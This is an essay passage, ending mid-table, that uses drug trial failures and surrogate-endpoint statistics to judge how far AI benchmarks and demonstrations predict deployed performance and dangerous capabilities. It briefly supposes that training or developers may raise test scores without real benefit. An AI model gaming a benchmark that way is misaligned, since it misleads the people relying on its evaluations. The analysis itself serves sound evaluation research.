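# What drug development failures teach about extrapolating from early AI capability demonstrations

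## From early result to real use: the drug pipeline and the AI pipeline

Forecasts about AI often start from an early result, such as a model passing a virology exam or breaking into a practice network. A *demonstration* is any early result, whether a benchmark score, a staged task or a single striking success, that someone offers as evidence that an AI system has a capability. *Deployed performance* is what the system achieves when real users or agents apply it to real work and someone measures the outcome that matters. Forecasters have to judge how much a demonstration reveals about deployed performance.

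Drug development is a useful comparison because it has decades of records showing both how promising a compound looked early on and whether it ended up helping patients. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human testing never reach the market, even though someone judged each of them promising enough to justify the expense.

### The stages of drug testing

Testing starts in the laboratory, first on cells in a dish and then on live animals. Researchers look for signs that a compound does what they hope. They must also find out whether it could cause serious harm before they give it to a person, according to *Step 2* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in America. Tests on cells are cheap and quick, but a dish has no liver to break the drug down and no bloodstream to carry it to the wrong organ. Animals have both, but their disease is usually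 one that researchers gave them, and many treatments that work in animals do nothing for people.

Human trials come in three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3* gives their usual size and length. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. Most are healthy volunteers, except in cancer trials, where doctors test on patients from the start. The doctors try different doses to learn how much the body tolerates and which side effects are common. They learn little about benefit, because healthy volunteers don't have the disease the drug is meant to treat.

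Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It gives researchers their first proper look at whether the drug works, but the FDA warns that these studies "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial". They are often too short as well. A six-month trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes will see very few strokes in either group. So researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure after eight weeks, as a substitute for the *true endpoint* because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself, here the number of patients who have a stroke.

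Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years. The standard design is the *randomized controlled trial* (RCT), which assigns patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so any difference in outcomes between the groups must come from the drug or from luck. A trial of this size can also give a usable estimate of the *effect size*, which is how much difference the drug makes, rather than just whether it makes any. If ten in every hundred untreated patients die and nine in every hundred treated patients die, the effect size is one fewer death per hundred patients. A big enough trial could establish that difference beyond reasonable doubt, but some patients might still decide it wasn't worth the side effects.

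After phase 3 the company applies for approval. The FDA has long wanted two large controlled trials, but in February 2026 its commissioner and another senior official announced that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would be the default. The change worried some of the former officials interviewed in Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Draft guidance followed in June. According to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the draft works as a sliding scale. A company whose single trial is only adequate needs strong support from related trials, but if the trial is highly persuasive, the early-phase data that justified running it may be enough. The FDA now has to decide how much weight to give early evidence, as forecasters do.

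Testing continues after approval, in what doctors call phase 4 or postmarketing surveillance. It covers more people over a longer time. According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, it also includes patients whom the strict entry rules of trials excluded. The larger number of people helps reveal rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a three in four chance that none of the 3,000 people given the drug in a trial will have it.

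### How many drugs get through

*Attrition* is the share of candidates that drop out between one stage of testing and the next. If 100 drugs enter phase 2 and 28 go on to phase 3, attrition at phase 2 is 72%.

The most widely cited success rates for drug development come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database. Analysts have published several editions of these rates, including a 2014 journal article and a 2021 report with BIO, the American biotechnology trade association. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives the phase-by-phase figures from both. The most recent update is in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024).

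| Years of data | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 | Win approval after applying | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Phase 2 is the hardest step in every row. That is the point where most drugs first meet the disease in a human being. (The FDA's own guide puts the phase 3 pass rate at 25 to 30%, about half of what these datasets give, and readers should ignore it on this point.)

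Other researchers get totals about twice as high. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) puts the chance of going from phase 1 to approval at 13.8%. Applying the older method to the same data gives 6.9%, so the change of method alone doubles the estimate. The older method multiplies together the pass rates for each phase, which gives too low a figure when an approved drug's phase 2 trial is missing from the database. Wong and colleagues instead traced each drug's path for each disease, and assumed that a drug had passed phase 2 if they found phase 1 and phase 3 trials but nothing in between.

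The success rate also depends on what is counted. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, so a drug tested in five cancers and approved for one counts as one success in five attempts. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each active ingredient once, up to its first approval, so the same drug counts as one success in one attempt. They followed 2,092 ingredients at 18 large companies and found an average success rate of 14.3% per company, with AbbVie at 8.1% and Amgen at 22.8%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of diseases. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programs reached approval, compared with 33.4% of programs for vaccines against infectious diseases.

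The downward trend in the table may be less bad than it looks, because a low pass rate can simply mean a stricter test. Chancellor reports that the phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and attributes this to companies now enrolling patients in phase 1 and checking surrogate endpoints there, so that they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. Stricter phase 1 testing cannot explain the whole trend, though, since pass rates in phases 2 and 3 have slipped as well.

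Failure rates show little trend over a longer period. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 published estimates and found average failure rates of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. About 77% of failures were biological, mostly because the drug did not work well enough or was not safe, and the rest were commercial, strategic or unexplained. Several of the researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so their conclusions about animals should be treated with care, but their failure rates match the industry's own. Because some drugs are dropped for reasons that don't show the early evidence was wrong, such as a competitor getting there first, the 90% figure must somewhat overstate how often early promise proves false.

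Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry did not change from the year before, but that 75% of the drugs that small companies found or designed with AI passed phase 1, a much higher rate than for similar companies' drugs. The drugs developed with AI did no better than the others in phase 2, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare. Because the sample is small and phase 1 mostly tests safety and dosage, it is too early to conclude that AI produces drugs that work better.

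### The ladder of evidence for AI

AI capabilities have no fixed sequence of phases, but it is possible to rank the evidence by how close it stands to real use.

The lowest rung is the staged demonstration, in which someone picks a task, sets it up and shows the system doing it, perhaps once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such a success establishes that the capability exists and so sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A single success doesn't show how often the system would manage it again.

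A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, adds that rate and lets researchers compare models. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. Real work does not come from that source. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result is close to the claim that the model can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but very far from the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which therefore needs more evidence.

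The key property of a benchmark is its *predictive validity*, which is how closely results on the test track results on the true endpoint. Researchers often express it as a correlation. A coding test has high predictive validity if the models that score highest on it also finish the most real projects. Predictive validity is different from attrition, because even if a test ranked drugs almost perfectly, nine in ten could still fail if there were few good drugs to begin with.

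The next stage is the realistic simulated task, in which the system has to do a whole job in an artificial setting, such as breaking into a mock company network instead of answering questions about networks. These tasks are longer, include dead ends and require the system to notice its own mistakes, but they leave out the people who would be using the system.

Uplift studies measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 40% complete it with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points. The best of these studies are randomized controlled trials, close in design to a phase 3 drug trial. Their results reflect whether people ask the model the right questions, whether they catch its errors, and how far they would have got without it,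 which tests of the model alone cannot show.

Field use is the final stage. It adds real stakes, the full range of users and enough time for rare failures to appear, much as phase 4 does for drugs. But it usually lacks a comparison group. A company that speeds up after adopting an AI tool might have sped up anyway, so field evidence is not better than an uplift study in every respect. Developers also don't have to follow the stages in order, so the public may be using a model before anyone has run an uplift study on it.

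At every stage, the score depends on both the model and *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and practice that testers use to draw out its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and working steps, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The closest equivalent in medicine is finding the right dose, but drug companies settle the dose before the large trials, whereas users can keep finding better ways to run a model for as long as they have access to it.

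So a model's failure on a test is weak *rule-out evidence*, meaning evidence that a system lacks a capability, which lets people set a risk aside for now. This matters most near a *dangerous capability threshold*, a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer or regulator, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One example is the point where a model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Developers hope to see warning signs well before a model reaches the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can count on this, because the gap between the warning sign and the danger may be smaller than expected, or the two may arrive together.

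A demonstration sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but only for the task demonstrated and under the same conditions. It can still lead people to expect too much in other settings. A model that has once broken into a practice network has shown it can do that, but it may still fail against most real networks.

### Three ways an early result can mislead

An early result can measure the wrong thing. A drug can improve a blood test without helping the patient, and a model can write code that passes every automatic check but that no engineer would accept. The heart-rhythm drugs tested in the CAST trial are the classic medical example.

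It can also come from an unrepresentative setting. Here the measure may be right, since an animal that recovers from a stroke really has recovered, but hospital patients differ from laboratory animals in ways that matter. The stroke drug NXY-059 failed at this step. For AI, the setting can overstate a model's ability, as when nobody is defending a practice network, or understate it, as when a test leaves out tools that a determined attacker would use.

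People may also have noticed the result only because it was large. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50%, and each takes a test of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. If only its developer publishes a score, readers will wrongly believe that the model is better than the others, but it will most likely score about 50% on new questions. Results that people select for being large tend to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. This may help explain why the effects in the landmark cancer experiments shrank when other laboratories repeated them.

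These problems need different remedies. Repeating the same test on fresh cases is enough to expose the winner's curse. It won't expose a bad surrogate, because a drug that reliably improves a blood test will improve it again. It also won't expose an unrepresentative setting unless the researchers change the setting. So a result that has been replicated many times can still be a poor guide to real use.

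## The heart-rhythm drugs of the CAST trial: when a surrogate endpoint misleads

In the 1980s, doctors knew that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra, badly timed beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Many people have such beats after a heart attack, often without feeling them, and these survivors are about four times as likely to die of heart trouble as those without the extra beats. Sudden death after a heart attack usually happens when the heart's rhythm breaks down, so it seemed obvious that suppressing the extra beats would save lives.

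The FDA had approved both drugs for patients with dangerous or severely troublesome rhythm disorders. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms, although no trial had shown that suppressing extra beats prevented deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the drugs' known ability to make some rhythm problems worse. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

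### What the trial found

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began enrolling patients in June 1987. It tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine in people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

The trial's design favored the surrogate, because the main comparison included only patients in whom a drug had already improved it. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main comparison. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 2,309 patients who entered this first stage and 1,727 who responded well enough to continue. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these 1,727 patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.

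The investigators expected the drugs to help and did not aim to show harm, so they planned a one-sided statistical test for benefit only. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the independent board that monitored the results asked for a boundary for harm as well, before it had seen any data. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board knew the groups only as X and Y, and it decided to wait because these were about 5% of the deaths expected in the trial. (Late reports from the clinics would have changed the count to 10 against 22, a smaller gap in the same direction.) By April 1989 the gap was much harder to attribute to chance. The group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs, and the board stopped the encainide and flecainide parts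 of the trial.

In the final count, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died or had a cardiac arrest after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Excluding the eight people whom doctors resuscitated, there were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo. Most of the excess came from failures of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had little warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths.

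Moricizine had looked slightly better than placebo at that point, so the trial continued with it as the only drug. This time the investigators also included a placebo group in the two-week tryout period, during which 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

A later analysis of the CAST patients shows why clinical experience had misled doctors. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer rhythm-related deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. People whose beats are easy to suppress have healthier hearts to begin with, but a doctor who compared the two groups would naturally conclude that suppression was saving lives. The randomized comparison showed that the drugs made even these healthier patients more likely to die.

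Extrapolating from a failure is as risky as extrapolating from a success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since extended CAST's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial never tested, even though it enrolled only patients who had recently had a heart attack and were at unusually high risk.

### One surrogate, different drugs

The same surrogate can be reliable for one treatment and misleading for another, so researchers can't test it once and classify it as good or bad. Cholesterol is an example. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) cites an analysis of 50 randomized trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Soon afterwards, in a Scandinavian trial,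 the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

After the statins, cholesterol looked like a surrogate with a strong record, but it failed to predict the effect of torcetrapib, which Pfizer developed to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, with about 15,000 patients, torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. Both changes are associated with longer life, but 93 patients taking torcetrapib with a statin died, compared with 59 taking the statin alone. Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and affected adrenal hormones, which may account for some of the harm.

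The same drug can also improve a surrogate in two diseases but extend survival in only one. Bevacizumab is a cancer drug that cuts off a tumor's blood supply. Researchers often judge such drugs by progression-free survival, the time until the tumor grows or the patient dies. In a large trial in advanced colorectal cancer, bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival from 6.2 to 10.6 months and median overall survival from 15.6 to 20.3 months. In advanced breast cancer, progression-free survival improved even more, from 5.9 to 11.8 months, but overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA had allowed the breast cancer use under accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate while further trials continue. It withdrew that approval in 2011, after those trials found smaller delays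 in tumor growth and still no gain in survival.

Everolimus, another breast cancer drug, followed the same pattern. According to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, it lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months in one trial without improving survival. Part of that gain may have appeared only because the frailest patients left the trial early due to side effects, so researchers never recorded when their tumors grew.

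### How a good marker makes a bad surrogate

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." They describe four causal routes by which a marker correlated with a disease can fail to show what a treatment does.

The marker may be associated with the harm without causing it. Stained fingers are common in people with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing off the stains doesn't prevent cancer. Or the marker may be part of only one of several pathways that cause the harm. A drug that blocks only that pathway will improve the marker more than it helps the patient, because the disease still progresses through the others.

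A treatment can also help patients in ways the surrogate doesn't measure, so the surrogate understates the benefit. This seems to happen with checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for doctors, reports that a common surrogate, progression-free survival, appears insensitive to the drugs' longer-term effect on survival.

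The most important route, according to Fleming and DeMets, is that the treatment affects the body in some other way, unrelated to the disease and often unknown. This is the most likely explanation for the CAST and torcetrapib results, though Fleming and DeMets stress that explanations after the fact are speculative. This route is also the hardest to guard against, because studying the disease more closely will not reveal a drug's side effects.

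A made-up example shows how such a side effect can turn a benefit into harm. Suppose that of 1,000 untreated patients, 500 have many extra heartbeats and an 8% risk of dying, while the other 500 have few and a 2% risk. A drug cuts the number of patients with many extra heartbeats from 500 to 100, but also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
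| Patients with many extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Their risk of death | 8% | 12% |
| Patients with few extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Their risk of death | 2% | 6% |
| Total deaths | 50 | 66 |

If the drug only suppressed extra beats, deaths would fall from 50 to 26, but they rise to 66. Yet the drug does reduce extra beats, and in both groups the patients with fewer of them are less likely to die. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. They showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed.

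The best-known formal definition of a valid surrogate came from the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. His first three criteria are that the treatment affects the surrogate, that it affects the true endpoint, and that the surrogate is associated with the true endpoint. The fourth is much more demanding. Once you know a patient's surrogate value (S), also knowing their treatment (T) must not help you predict their outcome (Y), or P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). The drug in the table fails this test because, among patients with few extra beats, 6% of the treated die, compared with 2% of the untreated.

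Prentice's last criterion clearly defines a perfect surrogate, but it is hard to use. Researchers can check it only in a trial that has already measured the true endpoint, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. The calculation can also go wrong when an unmeasured factor, such as general frailty, affects both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Even a surrogate that captures one drug's full effect on the true endpoint may miss some of another drug's effect.

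### Comparing trials instead of patients

To decide whether to trust a surrogate for a new drug, we need to know whether past drugs that improved the surrogate more also helped patients more. This property is called *trial-level surrogacy*, which means that changes in the surrogate predict changes in the true endpoint across many interventions, not only across individuals. Marc Buyse and colleagues set out a standard way to measure it in 2000.

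Researchers plot each randomized trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis. They then fit a straight line through the points and calculate R², the share of the variation in true-endpoint effects that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the line has no predictive value, to 1, where the effect on the surrogate exactly predicts the effect on the true endpoint.

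The results can differ starkly from what doctors see in their own patients. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those in whom the surgeon found no cancer left, which is called a complete response, relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses barely predicted its effect on relapses and deaths.

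Part of the reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they get, so the measures correlate even without any effect from the drug. Doctors also react to the surrogate, and if they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, erasing the difference between the original treatments.

Other surrogates are more reliable. In one common type of early breast cancer, treatment effects on the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies correlated strongly with effects on overall survival across eight trials (trial-level R² of 0.85). It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, compared with 13 years for a fifth to die, so a valid surrogate could halve the wait for a result.

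A high R² can also decline. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival. A later analysis of the same relationship in 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the decline to new drugs that patients could take after their tumors began to grow again, which weakened the link between the first treatment and the date of death.

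Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect to work out how large an improvement in the surrogate a drug must produce, which R² doesn't measure. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit with reasonable confidence, given the scatter around the line. If the scatter is wide, the threshold is high, and it may be higher than any existing treatment can reach. In that case the surrogate is useless for approving drugs, even though it correlates with the outcome.

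Surrogates also tend to make treatments look more effective. Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 trials that used a surrogate as their main measure with 101 that used an outcome patients care about. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that the surrogate trials found effects over 40% larger, with an adjusted ratio of odds ratios of 1.46. If a typical trial with a patient-relevant outcome found that treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.5, a similar trial with a surrogate would report about 2.2. The confidence interval starts at 1.05, so the true gap may be small, and the two sets of trials tested different treatments. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* suggests the same pattern for drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates, but its comparison included only three later trials with patient-relevant outcomes, all it could find.

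A forecaster should therefore expect the effect on the real outcome to be smaller than the effect on the surrogate, even when both go in the same direction. But the 40% figure comes from medical trials, and there is no reason to think the same discount applies to AI benchmarks.

### Treating each change to an AI system as a trial

Companies that build products on language models face a similar choice many times a week. When a new prompt, search method or model scores better on a set of automatic tests, they can release it immediately or first run an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some users get the new version and others the old one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to this decision. Each change to the system corresponds to a drug trial, the change in test score to the effect on the surrogate, and the change in user behavior to the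 effect on the true endpoint.

Schultzberg, a statistician at Spotify, distinguishes four claims that people may have in mind when they call an AI test "valid".

| Level | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Output | An automatic grader agrees with human graders about individual answers |
| Cross-system | A benchmark agrees with human preferences about which models are better |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the change affects each user's outcome only through the surrogate |
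| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the test predicts the effect on users |

Developers mostly collect the first two kinds of evidence, but a decision to release something based on test scores alone depends on the last kind. The unit level is equivalent to Prentice's criterion, and Schultzberg proves that it neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it.

The proof consists of two constructed cases. Let T be 1 for users who get a change and 0 for the rest. In the first case, each change raises the surrogate S by d, and the outcome Y equals S × c/d plus random noise. Separate coin flips set d to 1 or 2 and c to +1 or −1. Within any one experiment, T affects Y only through S, so Prentice's criterion holds. But the total effect on users is d × c/d, which equals c. Whether S rises by 1 or by 2, the change has a 50% chance of harming users.

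In the second case, which is the reverse of the first, each change adds the same amount d to both S and Y, and S and Y each have their own random noise. Across changes, the effect on S exactly equals the effect on Y, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect. But S is only a noisy reading for any single user. Even when S is known, learning whether the user got the change improves the prediction of Y, so Prentice's criterion fails in every experiment.

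Real products are unlikely to flip between help and harm at random, as in the first case. But the proof shows that no amount of evidence from within one experiment can rule this out, and that doing so requires a record of many past changes.

### Reading the record of past changes

Such a record is noisy because every test has a limited number of questions and every A/B test a limited number of users. Noise makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that the R² in the raw data tends toward the true R² multiplied by two reliability ratios, one for each measurement. A reliability ratio is the variance of the real effects across changes, divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. In Schultzberg's example, the real effects on the test have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. For the effects on users, the real variance and the noise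 variance are equal, so the ratio is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the R² in the raw data will tend toward 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might throw away a useful test. It can avoid this by estimating the noise in each measurement and subtracting it before calculating R². This works well on average in simulations with 200 past changes, but the estimates become erratic when noise greatly exceeds signal.

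The same example gives a surrogate threshold effect. Suppose the team will accept a 10% risk that a released change fails to help users. Under Schultzberg's model, a change that raises the test score by 2.94 percentage points has a predicted benefit to users of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Zero is 1.28 standard deviations below that prediction, so under a normal distribution the risk of no benefit is 10%. The team can therefore release any change that gains at least 2.94 points and drop any that loses more than about 3. It must run an A/B test on everything in between, which is about 80% of changes even with a fairly good surrogate.

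Many companies use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader may score a certain style higher. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, the grader is three percentage points less likely to mark good answers as good when they come from the new version, which makes a true gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25. Adding more questions would not correct this bias and would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

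Schultzberg then tries the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomized tests of its headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliability ratios of 0.93 and 0.74, so a strong relationship would have been visible despite the noise, but the corrected R² was 0.023. A team would have needed a gain of 134 points, on a scale that goes up to 100, to release a headline on the rating alone, so the method correctly required an A/B test for every headline.

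This is a weak test of AI evaluations in general, because Schultzberg picked a rating of headline clarity that was not designed to predict clicks. But the example does show that a precise measurement can be almost useless for predicting the outcome someone cares about. The R² for tests that companies rely on would be more informative, but those records are mostly private.

Pooling different kinds of change creates the opposite error. A dataset might combine minor prompt edits with upgrades to much better models. Within each group, gains on the test may not predict gains for users. But the upgrades do better on both measures, so a graph of all the changes slopes upward. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is 0 within each group and 0.81 when the groups are combined. Comparing benchmark scores across models of very different ability is an extreme version of this. GPT-4 beating GPT-2 both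 on an exam and at work is little evidence that a model scoring three points higher than its rival will do better work. It is more useful for predicting whether the next generation of models will be more capable than this one.

### What happens once people trust the surrogate

Suppose a company has found a good surrogate and starts releasing high-scoring changes without A/B tests. It then learns nothing about how those changes affect users. It still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but high scores could stop predicting benefits to users without those tests revealing it. This would likely happen because developers or the training process raised scores in ways that do nothing for users.

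Schultzberg simulates such a breakdown. The company has accepted a 10% risk of releasing changes that don't help, but after the breakdown 31% of its releases don't help. Watching the remaining A/B tests catches the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. If the company also runs A/B tests on a random 40% of its high-scoring changes, it catches the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of releases.

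American doctors were in much the same position before CAST. They prescribed the drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and could see that the extra beats went away. Some patients died, but heart patients often do, and without a placebo group nobody could tell that more were dying than would have without the drugs. CAST served as a random audit, but only after hundreds of thousands of people had taken the drugs.

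### What a dangerous capability benchmark would need

Developers also use benchmarks as surrogates for danger. A model's score on a virology exam, for instance, may influence whether its developer thinks the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The true endpoint is real-world harm, which nobody can ethically produce in an experiment. At best, researchers can measure how much a model helps people with a safe laboratory task that needs similar skills, which is still a surrogate, though a much closer one than an exam score.

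A trial-level test would need to compare many pairs of systems, measuring for each pair the difference in benchmark score and the difference in how well people do when randomly assigned to use one or the other. The systems would have to be the same kind as the one the developer wants to judge. Results from plain chatbots, for example, may not apply to an agent that can search the literature and order supplies. Testers would also have to put similar effort into eliciting each system's best performance, or the graph would partly show differences in the testers' skill.

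The human experiments would have to be large. With 100 people in each group, an uplift from 30% to 40% would have a standard error of almost seven percentage points. If true uplift also varied across models by about seven points, the reliability ratio would be 0.5, and noise alone would halve the apparent R².

Cancer researchers have drawn useful conclusions from 8 to 22 trials, but those trials included thousands of patients between them. Schultzberg's simulations of automatic release rules use 100 to 400 past changes, and even with 100, one record in five leads to more bad releases than the team had agreed to accept. Nobody seems to have counted the pairs available for dangerous capabilities, but there can't be many. Each pair takes a controlled experiment with human participants, and an experiment that compares one model with an internet search adds only one point to the graph. If a benchmark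 had five such points and no real relationship to uplift, chance would produce an R² above 0.77 about one time in twenty.

A developer that saves expensive human trials for models with worrying benchmark scores collects no trial evidence about models with reassuring scores, which are the ones it releases with weaker safeguards. To find out whether a low score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, the developer would have to run the full experiment on some models it already believes are safe.

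## The stroke drug NXY-059: why animal results fail in patients

The drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats in patients, but that didn't save lives. NXY-059 failed at an earlier point. It protected the brains of rats, mice and monkeys after a stroke, but this protection did not appear in people.

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Cells next to the blockage die quickly, but many around them survive for hours. Researchers have long looked for drugs to keep those cells alive. AstraZeneca's NXY-059 was meant to do this by trapping free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells when the blood supply fails. In animals it shrank the infarct, the area of dead tissue, by 43% on average.

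Many other treatments had also looked good in animals. In *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006) reviewed about 3,500 papers and found 1,026 candidate treatments, of which doctors had tried 114 in patients. Those 114 had reduced damage in animals by 31% on average, compared with 24% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. For about half of the 114, the first report in patients came out before the first report from the standard animal model, so animal results can't have been the reason for choosing them.

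NXY-059 had much stronger animal evidence than most stroke drugs. O'Collins and colleagues identified it as one of the treatments that had been widely tested and had an above-average effect. Taken together, its animal studies also met every criterion on a checklist that a panel of academics and drug companies had drawn up in 1999, after earlier failures. The panel asked for results from more than one laboratory, in both sexes, in primates as well as rodents, and on behavior as well as infarct size.

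### One weak success and one clear failure

The first large trial, SAINT I, gave 1,722 patients a three-day infusion of NXY-059 or placebo, starting within six hours of the stroke. Its main outcome was disability after 90 days on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (bedridden and needing constant care). Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006) reported that the drug raised the odds of a better score by a factor of 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.42 and a p value of 0.038. The drug did not improve scores on a standard neurological examination or a scale of everyday activities, and it did not reduce deaths.

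A p value of 0.038 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Such a result is at most about nine times as likely to come from a drug that works as from one that does nothing. Suppose a forecaster had given NXY-059 a 5% chance of working before the trial, which would have been generous given the field's record. The result would then raise the odds from 1:19 to at most about 9:19, a probability of roughly one in three.

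SAINT II was almost twice the size of SAINT I, with 3,306 patients and the same main outcome. The odds ratio was 0.94, slightly in favor of placebo, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.06. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, 2007) reported no benefit on any secondary measure either. In SAINT I, an unplanned analysis had found less bleeding in the brain among patients who received the clot-dissolving drug alteplase as well as NXY-059. The investigators planned a test of this result in SAINT II and found no such difference.

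*NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke* (Diener, Lees and colleagues, 2008) pooled the patients from both trials and found an odds ratio of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.13. About one patient in six died, with or without the drug. The drug may still have a very small benefit, but far less than it had in animals.

### How the experiments exaggerated the effect

After SAINT II, *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the animal studies. Nine publications reported infarct sizes, for 408 animals in all. Only three of them reported assigning animals to treatment at random, and the drug looked much better in the other six.

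| Feature of the experiment | Infarct reduction in studies with it | In studies without it |
|---|---|---|
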